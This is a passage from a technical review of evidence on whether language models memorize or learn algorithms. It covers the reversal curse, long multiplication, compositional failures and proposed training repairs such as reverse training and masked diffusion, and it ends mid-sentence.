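# The reversal curse, long multiplication and compositional failures as evidence that language models memorize

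## What it means to memorize or to learn an algorithm

Researchers disagree about what large language models learn from the human writing they are trained on. The models might mostly store that text and reproduce it in new arrangements, or they might acquire rules that also work on cases absent from it. Researchers often cite three failures as evidence that models mostly store text. Models miss facts when asked for them in reverse, get long multiplications wrong, and do poorly at combining steps they can do one at a time.

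The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to produce A when asked about B. In a famous example from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. The researchers reproduced the failure by training models on facts about invented people. They take it seriously because the two sentences state the same fact. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. A system that manages only one direction looks as if it had stored a string of words, and Berglund and colleagues wrote of "a basic inability to generalize beyond the training data".

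The suspicion that language models memorize multiplication comes from their failures on larger numbers. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and that accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. A child who has learned the school method can still use it on longer numbers, whereas memorized products cover only a limited set of problems. Newer models still make mistakes. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) lists 127 × 82 (which is 10,414) among the problems that GPT-5.2 got wrong.

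Dziri and colleagues also tested models on logic grid puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in each house in a row and with which pet. Applying one clue is easy, but filling the grid means applying many in a sensible order, each to the result of the last. The models got most single steps right but went wrong in combining them. This is a failure of compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that were each learned separately. Dziri and colleagues suspected that the models had memorized the single steps and were relying mostly on "shallow, rote learning".

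All three readings rely on a wrong answer as evidence of how the model produces its answers. Whether that inference is sound depends on how these models work.

### How a model is trained and how it answers

The models discussed here are autoregressive transformers. A transformer is a type of neural network, and "autoregressive" means that it is trained to predict each token (a word, a piece of a word or a short run of digits) from the tokens before it. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Good predictions lower the training error whether they come from a rule or from recall. Fine-tuning continues this process on a chosen dataset after the main training.

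This procedure is directional. A sentence that names Tom Cruise before his mother trains the model to predict her name from his, but not his name from hers. Berglund and colleagues sketched this explanation for the reversal curse and left others to test it.

Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay fixed. The user's question goes into the context window, the text that the model can process while it answers. A fact used in an answer can therefore come from the weights or from the context, and the difference matters a great deal for the reversal curse. When Berglund and colleagues put "A is B" into the prompt, along with three worked demonstrations, GPT-3 models of four sizes gave the reverse 97 to 100% of the time. The models could evidently reverse a statement in the prompt but not one they had seen only in training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning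 and finetuning* (2025) also reports an advantage for context over finetuning, which was modest on reversals built from nonsense words and much larger on syllogisms.

To produce a token, a language model sends its input once through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, note that a longer input lets the model do more operations in parallel but not more in sequence. The limit on sequential operations may still be high. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated an upper bound of 11,662 elementary operations in sequence for Google's Gemma 3 27B at its maximum input length. This limit is clearly not the obstacle to four-digit multiplication, since Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, used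 a special training method to get a two-layer network to do it without a mistake on their test set.

A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate results, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next forward pass. These written steps are called a chain of thought, or a scratchpad if they follow a fixed format. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

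### Recall, shortcuts and procedures

"Memorization" has a narrow and a broad meaning. In the narrow sense, which *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) treats as a prominent definition, a model memorizes when it outputs a training passage word for word. That would hardly cover a wrong answer to a multiplication problem. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, describes research that takes a broader view, in which models also patch together fragments that merely overlap or resemble each other. The broad sense is the relevant one for the three failures: a model memorizes when it produces an answer from stored training examples or fragments of them, so its success depends on having seen something similar.

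In the extreme case, the model is a lookup table. It answers 986 to 34 × 29 if that product was in the training text and otherwise guesses. We can't distinguish a complete table from real arithmetic by testing the model on familiar problems, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a big enough table can compute any function. But the table needed for multiplication grows quickly. There are 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers and 81 million products of two four-digit numbers, and each further digit on both numbers multiplies the count by a hundred. A model that memorizes should therefore do well on small problems and common ones, and on new problems only to the extent that their pieces were in the training data.

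Learning an algorithm means acquiring a procedure that gives correct answers on inputs of a kind or size not seen in training. Researchers call test cases in-distribution if they match the training data in kind and size, and out-of-distribution if they don't. Staying accurate on problems longer than any in training is called length generalization. A model that has learned an algorithm should do equally well whether or not a particular problem, or any part of it, was in the training data. However, a model that applies the right procedure but makes independent errors on 1% of its steps will complete a hundred steps without an error only about 37% of the time. A drop in accuracy on longer problems therefore does not by itself show that the model lacks the procedure.

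Shortcuts fall between memorizing and learning an algorithm. They are surface patterns that yield right answers on familiar inputs without the computation the task calls for. A shortcut can also work on inputs the model has never seen, as long as the pattern holds there. Its errors are systematic. Dziri and colleagues predicted that models would pick up the first and last digits of a product, and found that they did. The models also picked up its order of magnitude and its number of trailing zeros. A model can get any of these right and still get the whole answer wrong.

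Real models seem to fall nearer the middle of this range than its ends. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how several open models do short arithmetic problems. They found many small rules, which they called a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general procedure or a store of answers. For instance, one unit responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes the numbers in that band more probable. For 226 − 68, this unit and others each make the correct answer a little more probable, and together they usually single out 158. On the researchers' account, the models memorize the rules rather than the answers.

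Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, got at the same range by damage. From the open model OLMo-2 7B they removed components of the weights that are especially active when the model recites training text, and measured how much of its former accuracy survived on other tasks:

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |
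| Mathematics heavy in arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Facts from the weights (closed book) | 74–86% |
| Facts from a supplied text (open book) | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Arithmetic suffered much more than logic. The model may have memorized its sums, but Merullo and colleagues also left open the possibility that exact calculation needs specialized weights that few other tasks use. Damaging those weights would hurt a learned method as badly as it would hurt memorized sums.

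### Long multiplication, digit by digit

Multiplication makes a good test case because one can say exactly what each digit of the answer depends on. Number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. Let $c_k$ be digit k of the product and $r_k$ the carry that it passes on. Write $t_k$ for the total at place k, and start with no carry, so that $r_{-1} = 0$. The method, which Bai and colleagues set out in much the same way, is then:

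$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad t_k = r_{k-1} + s_k, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor t_k / 10 \rfloor$$

For each place, the algorithm multiplies all the pairs of digits whose positions add up to that place, sums the results and adds the carry from the right. The last digit of that total goes into the answer, and the remaining digits become the carry for the next place. For 34 × 29, the digits are $a_0 = 4$, $a_1 = 3$, $b_0 = 9$ and $b_1 = 2$.

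| Place k | Pairs of digits | Sum $s_k$ | Carry in | Total $t_k$ | Digit $c_k$ | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 9 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 × 2, 3 × 9 | 35 | 3 | 38 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 × 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 986.

In 34 × 29 = 986, the final 6 depends only on the 4 and the 9. Changing the other two digits doesn't affect it, as 44 × 29 = 1,276 and 34 × 39 = 1,326 show. A table of the hundred products of one-digit numbers is therefore enough to find the last digit of any product, however long the numbers. The tens digit, 8, depends on all four input digits, and changing any one of them by 1 changes it. It becomes 7 in 44 × 29 and 2 in 34 × 39, and it becomes 1 in 35 × 29 = 1,015 and 5 in 34 × 28 = 952.

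Multiplication gets harder as the numbers get longer. Counting from 0 at the right, digit k of the answer depends on every product $a_i b_j$ with i + j up to k, because the earlier products affect it through carries. With two four-digit numbers, $c_0$ depends on one product and $c_3$ on ten, which together involve all eight input digits. Digits further left depend on even more products, but the leftmost is easy to estimate. For example, 34 × 29 is roughly 30 × 30, so 9 is a decent guess for the first digit. Neither a small table nor a rough estimate is enough for the middle digits. Bai and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a small model in the ordinary way on four-digit problems. The model learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one first, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between.

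They had even made the task easier by writing the numbers backwards, units first, so that the model could work in the order of the carries. In ordinary notation, a model that answers straight away must start with the leftmost digit, before it has written down any carries.

### Four ways to put the question

"Can the model multiply?" has no single answer, because a tester can put the question under four quite different conditions.

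If the model has to answer at once, it must do all its reasoning inside the network, in the few forward passes it takes to write the answer. Reasoning without written intermediate steps is called latent reasoning. Most of the striking failures come from this condition, which is severe. Few people could multiply 4,827 by 3,916 in their heads, and nobody would infer from that that they had memorized the multiplications they can do.

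A model can be far more accurate when it is allowed to write out its steps. In experiments by He and colleagues, open reasoning models worked through two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, but their written steps were erased before they answered. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Pupils also do long multiplication on paper, so success with written steps is still fair evidence that a model has learned a procedure if it extends to problems longer than those in training. It is weaker evidence if the model succeeds only at the problem sizes it was trained on, as happened with the GPT-3 models that Dziri and colleagues trained on worked solutions.

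The tester can also supply the relevant fact in the context. This open-book condition distinguishes between the ability to reason from a fact and the ability to find it in the weights. A model that reads that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then names Pfeiffer's son has shown that it can read and infer, but its stored knowledge may still work in only one direction.

Finally, the model may use a calculator or write and run code. A correct product then shows that the model gave the tool the right calculation, but provides almost no evidence about arithmetic in the weights. Outsiders cannot always tell whether a model used a tool. Bai and colleagues caution that some recent proprietary models that solve multi-digit multiplication may be relying on tools.

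### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers have studied this question in four ways, some of which support broader conclusions than others. One is controlled training, in which they choose the model's training data and so know for certain which test cases are new. Such an experiment can show that a particular way of training fails to produce a general rule, but not that every way would fail. Berglund and colleagues tried many variations and conceded that there could always be a setting they had missed.

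Proofs cover every model of a given design, including ones nobody has built, but they rely on assumptions. For example, the limits that He and colleagues derive hold once inputs are sufficiently long, which leaves open the input length at which a particular model will reach them.

Inspecting a network's internals addresses the dispute most directly, because to say that a model memorizes is to make a claim about its mechanism. But inspection requires access to the weights, which rules out most commercial models, and the researchers decide what to look for. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they sorted units into kinds of rule that a human could recognize.

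Only tests of deployed models can establish which failures persist in the systems people use. But outsiders don't know what data these models were trained on, and Berglund and colleagues called their conclusions from the celebrity questions somewhat tentative for that reason. The problem has probably grown since. If a current model correctly names Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it may have learned to reverse facts, or it may have trained on some of the many discussions of the reversal curse that give the answer.

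## Training on invented facts: the reversal curse

Training a model on invented facts avoids that difficulty. Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". No model's earlier training data mentioned her, so anything a model later got right about her had to come from sentences the researchers had chosen. They also knew whether each sentence put her name or her description first.

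They paired names and descriptions at random, so that a name gave no clue to its description, and they meant each description to fit only one person. Uniqueness matters because "A is B" does not always imply "B is A". For example, not every bird is a robin, even though a robin is a bird. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that swapping A and B in such a case may test for an invalid inference.

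### Thirty facts in each direction

The training data had three groups of 30 facts. In one group the name always came before the description, and in another it always came after. The third group gave the model examples of facts stated in both orders, in separate documents. Berglund and colleagues wrote each sentence in 30 ways, keeping the name and description in the same order, which made 3,600 documents of one short sentence each. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on these documents and then asked about the facts in the first two groups, using wordings not in the training data.

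The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave exactly the right answer this often:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. To reach 96.7%, the model had to do more than recite training sentences. It had never seen the question asking for the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", for example. It had learned the facts in a way that let it answer reworded questions but not reversed ones.

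A score of zero can hide partial learning. If training had made "Daphne Barrington" a thousand times more probable after her description, but another name was still more probable, the model would output the other name every time and score zero. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name after the description with that of a randomly chosen wrong name, for each of the 30 facts trained with the name first. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the wrong one.

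Nothing the researchers tried enabled the models to answer in the reverse direction. They varied the learning rate and batch size, and repeated the experiment on Llama-7B, an open model from Meta. They also enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each, but reverse accuracy stayed at 0.0%. However, they ran that last test only once, on the smallest GPT-3 model, so it provides little evidence about how more data would affect a large one.

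Another of their experiments used instructions instead of celebrities. The researchers wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as a question about a favorite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web". They made two datasets of instructions to answer each question with its paired answer, one with the question first and the other with the answer first. For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed directly by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. The researchers tested Llama models on the other 100. Accuracy was above 80% when the instructions had put the question first and below 7% when they had put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attribute the few correct answers in the second case to chance, since a model can sometimes be right by giving any trained answer that suits the question.

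In one respect, this result is worse for the models than the celebrity result. The training data contained a thousand examples pairing an answer-first instruction with a question-first exchange, and the models still did not extend the pattern to the remaining hundred instructions.

### The same facts in the prompt

The claim covers only facts learned in training, because the GPT-3 models could almost always reverse a fact in the prompt. But that control was rather easy. The prompt stated one fact about one person and then asked who the person was, so a model could succeed by copying the name. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* describes a stricter version, in which researchers put the entire celebrity dataset into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared the probability of the right name with those of three wrong ones. The model was almost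 always right, even though it had to find the relevant sentence among the others.

They then fine-tuned the same model on the same dataset, and its accuracy on reversed questions fell to nearly zero. Random guessing among four names would have given 25%. The model did worse because it gave the highest probability to names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the description, and Daphne Barrington's name had only come at the beginning.

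This makes the zeros harder to interpret, because they partly reflect a learned habit about which names come last, and that habit could hide a weak association between a description and the correct name. Berglund and colleagues ran one small experiment that avoids this problem. They trained Llama-7B on a single fact about Barrington by prompt tuning, a method that adjusts a few artificial input vectors and leaves the weights unchanged. They then compared how well the model predicted her name after her own description and after other people's. A general habit of avoiding her name would affect both equally. The model predicted her name no better after her own description than after the others.

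### A failure of meta-learning

Up to a point, Berglund and colleagues call the reversal curse a failure of logic, but they add that nobody can test directly whether a model has deduced "B is A". Language models learn to predict what people would write, not what is true, so a model could in principle make the deduction without its predictions showing it.

Their main charge is about prediction itself. People often state a fact both ways round, sometimes within one document. A text that contains "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" is therefore more likely than most to contain the reverse. Write n and d for a name and a description that the training data joins in the order "n is d", and n′ and d′ for a name and a description paired at random. Then, in the distribution D from which the training text comes,

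$$P_D(\text{“}d \text{ is } n\text{”}) > P_D(\text{“}d' \text{ is } n'\text{”})$$

A good predictor that had learned this regularity from billions of sentences would raise the probability of the reversed sentence whenever it trained on the forward one. Meta-learning is learning from earlier training how to learn from new examples, and Berglund and colleagues conclude that these models are poor at it.

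This reading is persuasive because it judges the models by what they were trained to do. Even a system that only imitated text, without regard to truth, should do better. One could object that the models treated the made-up celebrities as an exception to the usual regularity. The facts stated in both orders were included to address that objection, and they made no difference.

People have trouble with reversal too: most of us recite the alphabet much more slowly backwards. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as stark as the one they found in models, where learning in one direction gave no detectable help in the other.

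### Biographies from scratch

Fine-tuning adds a few facts to a model already trained on much of the internet, and it may be a bad way to teach the model anything. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this possible problem by training models from scratch. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Every biography began with the person's name. They also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, to teach them what the questions meant, and tested them on the other half.

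In the forward direction, success depended on how varied the biographies were. When each person had a single biography with its sentences in a fixed order, the models correctly answered 9.7% of questions about the people in the test half. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%. This is close to direct evidence that models trained on one repeated wording mostly stored the text, while those trained on varied wordings stored facts they could use.

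Training on varied biographies did not help models answer in the reverse direction. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models all six attributes of a person and asked only for the first name, accuracy was near zero, even in larger models trained on 50 times as many people. Accuracy improved only when they rewrote the biographies to put at least some attributes before the first mention of the name, which, as they note, means the question no longer runs in reverse.

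These results answer the objection that fine-tuning caused the failure. They also show that a model can use a fact flexibly enough to answer new questions about it and still be unable to get from the attributes to the name. The word "memorize" tends to conflate these two abilities.

### Estimating the effect of a sentence

A third line of evidence comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which examined much larger pretrained models, with up to 52 billion weights. Retraining such a model for every sentence of interest would take too much compute, so the paper uses influence functions, which estimate how the model's output would change if its training data contained one more sequence.

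Let θ be the model's weights, N the number of training sequences and z the new sequence. Let f be the log-probability of some completion, such as "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was". The estimated change in f is

$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here L is the training error on z, and its negative gradient is the direction in which training on z would push the weights. The matrix G measures how strongly changes in the weights would disturb the model's other outputs, so its inverse shrinks the push in directions that would disturb them a lot. The constant λ keeps the weights from moving too far. Multiplying by the gradient of f then shows how much the remaining push would make the completion more probable.

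Grosse and colleagues asked which sentences would make a model more likely to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the invented name "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that mentioned the office before the name had a strong influence, even when the researchers changed the wording considerably. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply. The remaining influence was the same when they deleted the office from the sentence, so the sentence was only making the string "Zorald Pfaff" more familiar.

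The effect also appeared in translation. For an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, one training text that alternated English and Mandarin sentences had an influence of 0.116. When the researchers put each Mandarin sentence before its English counterpart, the influence fell to 0.030, not much above the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

The same study gives little support to the idea that language models mostly copy. Apart from famous quotations and similar passages, Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of an output reproducing a sentence from the training data. In the largest model, the training texts that most influenced an output often shared its theme rather than its wording. The models were therefore sensitive to order but also generalized in a fairly abstract way.

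They acknowledge that their method has a serious limitation. It estimates the effect of a small change to a finished model, so if models learn to reverse facts through a larger reorganization during training, influence functions could miss it. The biography experiments partly address this limitation, since Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch and still saw no reversal, although those models were far smaller.

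### When the answer is among the options

In the tests so far, models had to produce the missing name without being given options. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open chat models on the same invented celebrities and added a multiple-choice test with four options in the prompt. Each model learned about some people from sentences that began with the name and about others from sentences that began with the description. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models for each group. Answers written without options are scored by how many of the correct words they contain.

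| Order in training | Question | Open answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name given, description wanted | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description given, name wanted | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Name given, description wanted | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | Description given, name wanted | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The open answers show the usual reversal curse, but the multiple-choice scores do not fit it. When the training sentences put a person's name first, the models could usually pick the right name for a description from the options, though they had almost never produced it without them. When the training sentences put the description first, the same models did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions, even those they answered correctly without options.

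To find the reason, Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. These facts usually began with a name, whichever way the question ran. Starting with a name helps when the model learned the fact as "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", since the name leads it to the description, but hurts when the model learned the fact only from description to name. One model had trained on sentences that described the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" and then named him as Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him.

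Lin and colleagues thought that a name's appearing alongside a description in training could not fully explain why the models picked it. Names and descriptions appeared together just as often in the description-first documents, but the models failed in that case.

They take the good scores as evidence that models grasp that A and B are equivalent and merely have trouble recalling facts backwards. But a model could score well without grasping the equivalence. When it sees four names, it can recall each one's description in the trained direction and check which description matches the question, without reversing anything. This would also explain why Gemini failed so badly after fine-tuning, since in that test the four names were not in the prompt and the researchers only compared the names' probabilities.

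Still, the result narrows the possible interpretations of the reversal curse. A model can fail to retrieve a name from a description even though it has learned the fact connecting them and can use that fact once it sees the name. Anyone who tested the models only with open questions would have concluded that they had not learned the connection.

The dependence on order persisted when Lin and colleagues extended training on the description-first sentences from 3 passes through the data to 20. Multiple-choice scores remained at chance. They also added practice questions, with answers, about another set of invented people. The models improved on new questions about those people but not on questions about the original people.

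### From isolated sentences to pretraining

Invented facts give these experiments control but make their training data artificial. The fine-tuning data describes Daphne Barrington in 30 versions of one sentence and contains nothing else about her. In pretraining, a well-known fact recurs in many forms, often in both orders, and alongside related facts. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned existing models because pretraining would have cost too much, and they expected the variety of real training data to mask the curse for many facts.

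Surrounding facts alone can help a model answer reversed questions. The DeepMind researchers wrote 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the words with nonsense so that the model could not have seen the material before. After ordinary fine-tuning on these documents, Gemini did better than chance on reversed facts. The researchers suggest that it reached the answers indirectly. If a model has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the wings may be enough to link eagles with birds. This kind of association produces correct answers to reversed questions without deduction, but isolated sentences about celebrities don't supply the related facts it needs.

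Even Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies are a poor imitation of internet text, because they give the same six attributes for everybody and almost no connections between people. When the two researchers tested GPT-4 on real text, it gave the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* correctly 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. They offered this only as an illustration, since they could not know what GPT-4 had trained on; in any case, people read novels in only one direction.

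Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even trillions of tokens of training data won't supply the missing order for every fact, because of Zipf's law. Under this law, a few items account for a large share of all mentions, while most items are rare. For example, thousands of pages name the first woman in space, in both orders, but for most actors, only a handful may name the mother, and nearly all of those start with the actor.

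## Why training stores a fact in one direction, and what repairs it

The order of the training text matters so much because of what each training step changes. The effect already appears in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a language has only four words: Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan. The model is a table W, in which W[x, y] is the score of y as the next word after x. The softmax function turns each row of scores into probabilities:

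$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{W[x,y]}}{\sum_z e^{W[x,z]}}$$

Training on the text "Alice Bob" reduces the error −log p(Bob | Alice). With a step size of η, one step of gradient descent changes the table by

$$\Delta W[x,y]=\begin{cases}\eta\,(1-p(y\mid x)) & \text{if } x=\text{Alice},\ y=\text{Bob}\\ -\eta\,p(y\mid x) & \text{if } x=\text{Alice},\ y\neq\text{Bob}\\ 0 & \text{if } x\neq\text{Alice}\end{cases}$$

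The zero in the last case causes the asymmetry. The probability of Bob after Alice depends only on the scores in Alice's row, so this training never changes Bob's row, which holds the score for Alice after Bob.

Let all the scores start at zero, so that every word has a probability of 25% in every row. With η = 1, the first step adds 0.75 to W[Alice, Bob] and takes 0.25 from each of the other scores in that row, and Bob's probability after Alice rises to 48%. After ten steps on "Alice Bob" and ten on "Carol Dan", the scores are:

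| Previous word | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.89 | 2.67 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.89 | 2.67 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bob now has a probability of 92% after Alice, but Alice still has only 25% after Bob. More training would push the 92% towards 100% and leave the 25% unchanged. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* proves that, for a vocabulary of any size V, if the scores start at zero, the forward probability approaches 1 while the reverse probability stays at 1/V.

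A real model has no such table. Its words share weights, and its training text states many facts both ways round, which might teach it that facts are reversible. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) examines that possibility in a model only slightly more complex than the table. The training data states n facts forwards and all but one of them backwards as well. The paper proves that the error on the one missing reversal can stay high while the training error falls, because training on a pair (x, y) can raise the score for y given x without raising the score for x given y. Starting from weights that already handle reversal for other facts doesn't help. Berglund and colleagues had seen the same failure in GPT-3 when they added facts stated in both orders.

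### Reversals that would be errors

Forcing W[x, y] to equal W[y, x] would fix the reversal curse in the small model, but it would also make the model very poor at modeling language. "York" follows "New" far more often than "New" follows "York", and a symmetric table could not represent that difference.

Facts have the same problem. "A robin is a bird" can't be reversed the way the sentence about Valentina Tereshkova can. "Joe Biden is a car enthusiast" is one of many true descriptions of him, and a model that named Biden whenever someone asked for a car enthusiast would have generalized badly from it.

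Other relations reverse only if the wording changes too. If Alice's child is Bob, then Bob's parent is Alice, but swapping only the names gives "Bob's child is Alice", which is false. In general, a fact of the form A R B supports B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. To make this inference correctly, a model must have learned the inverse of R and whether it gives a single answer. For example, if Carol is Alice's mother, then Alice is Carol's daughter, but Carol may also have two other daughters.

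A good learner would therefore reverse some statements and leave others alone. The theory in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* does not cover how a model could learn which statements to reverse, and the paper warns of harmful "over-reversal". A high score on reversed questions is desirable only if the model also avoids reversing statements that don't hold in reverse, and the main tests of the repairs include no such statements.

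### Training on text written backwards

The most direct repair is to supply the missing order. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forward and once backward. If a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth ends with his mother's name, the backward copy starts with her name and ends with "Cruise". In the small model's notation, this copy trains W[B, A].

Accuracy depended on how Golovneva and colleagues reversed the training text. In an artificial task with names built from code words, accuracy with standard training was zero on facts tested in the direction missing from the training data. Reversing the order of all the words raised it to 95.8% for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names, probably because the model had to convert each name from its backward form. When the words within each name stayed in their normal order, accuracy was 100% for names of every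 length.

They also fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights on invented celebrities, reversing the order of random segments of up to 25 tokens. This raised the model's accuracy from 0% to 99.0% when it was asked for a name after training on name-first sentences, and from 4.0% to 70.0% when it was asked for a description after training on description-first sentences.

Pretraining brought much smaller gains. Golovneva and colleagues trained one model of 1.4 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and another on half of that text, both forward and reversed. Given a celebrity's parent, the first model named the celebrity 0.9% of the time and the second 3.6%. With ten attempts per question, the figures were 3.9% and 10.4%. The scores are low, but the models were small and were not fine-tuned for the task.

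The models do transfer what they learn from backward text to answers in ordinary English. But they don't have to infer the reverse of a fact, because the backward copy has already trained them to produce A after B.

### Changing what the model predicts

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, left the text as it was and changed the training objective, which is the prediction that training rewards. They used GLM, an open model that can learn in two ways. One is ordinary next-token prediction. The other is blank infilling, in which the trainer hides a stretch of text and the model restores it using the words on both sides. After fine-tuning on name-first sentences about the invented celebrities, the models scored as follows:

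| Model | Objective | Name given, description wanted | Description given, name wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-2B | Blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM-10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-10B | Blank infilling | 63.3% | 74.0% |

Each comparison used the same pretrained network and sentences, so the training objective must account for the difference. Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama, which is normally trained only to predict the next token. During fine-tuning, they hid 15% of the tokens and let the model use later words to restore them. The fine-tuned model still generated text from left to right. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from zero to 68.3% for the 7B model and 71.7% for the 13B model.

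The benefit was inconsistent on other tasks. On school mathematics problems rewritten to give the answer and ask for a missing quantity, accuracy rose from 5.3% to 6.5%. The method failed on invented people whose descriptions came before their names in training. When the question gave the name, the method made the right description more probable, but the model still rarely produced it. Lv and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in pretraining that one name can have many possible descriptions.

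### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models use a similar objective. They learn to restore randomly hidden tokens, and they generate text by filling in blanks over several rounds. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA and Dream, on statements that gave parent-child relationships in one direction. The models answered 44–54% of the reversed questions correctly. Three autoregressive models given the same training answered between 0.5% and 15.9% correctly, and the newest, Qwen-3.5, answered no more than 3%.

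The usual explanation for this is that masking A in "A is B" trains the model to recover A from B. The paper shows that this explanation is incomplete, because the blank comes before B in training but after B in the question "B is …". It isn't obvious why learning to fill the first blank should help the model fill the second.

The paper fills the gap for a model with one layer. When the blank is at position i and B is at position j, the contribution of B to the score for A is

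$$\alpha_{i,j}\,W[B,A]$$

where α is the share of attention that goes from the blank to B. In many modern models, position affects α but leaves W[B, A] alone. Training with the blank on the left therefore raises the same entry that the model needs when the blank is on the right. The model can use that entry as long as its attention still finds B on the other side. The paper proves that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, under an assumption about the statistics of the network that it calls an idealization.

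In an experiment that supports this account, researchers trained one-layer models on sequences of ten tokens in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital, and changed only how the models represented position. All of them scored above 98% in the trained order. Accuracy in the reverse order was 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the stored content, 43.1% with the method that LLaDA and Dream use, and 99.8% with one that shifts each attention score by a fixed amount for distance. A one-layer autoregressive model scored zero in the reverse order.

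Diffusion models still fail on many reversed questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes predictions that the architecture allows from those that a given question can elicit. If someone edits a fact by adjusting the model's response to one wording, the model may still fail to give the new fact when asked the reversed question.

### The identity bridge

All these repairs train the model to produce A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid that by adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom.

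Their theorem concerns a one-layer transformer that reads an entity s and a relation r and scores each possible answer y. Using W for its table of scores again, the model computes

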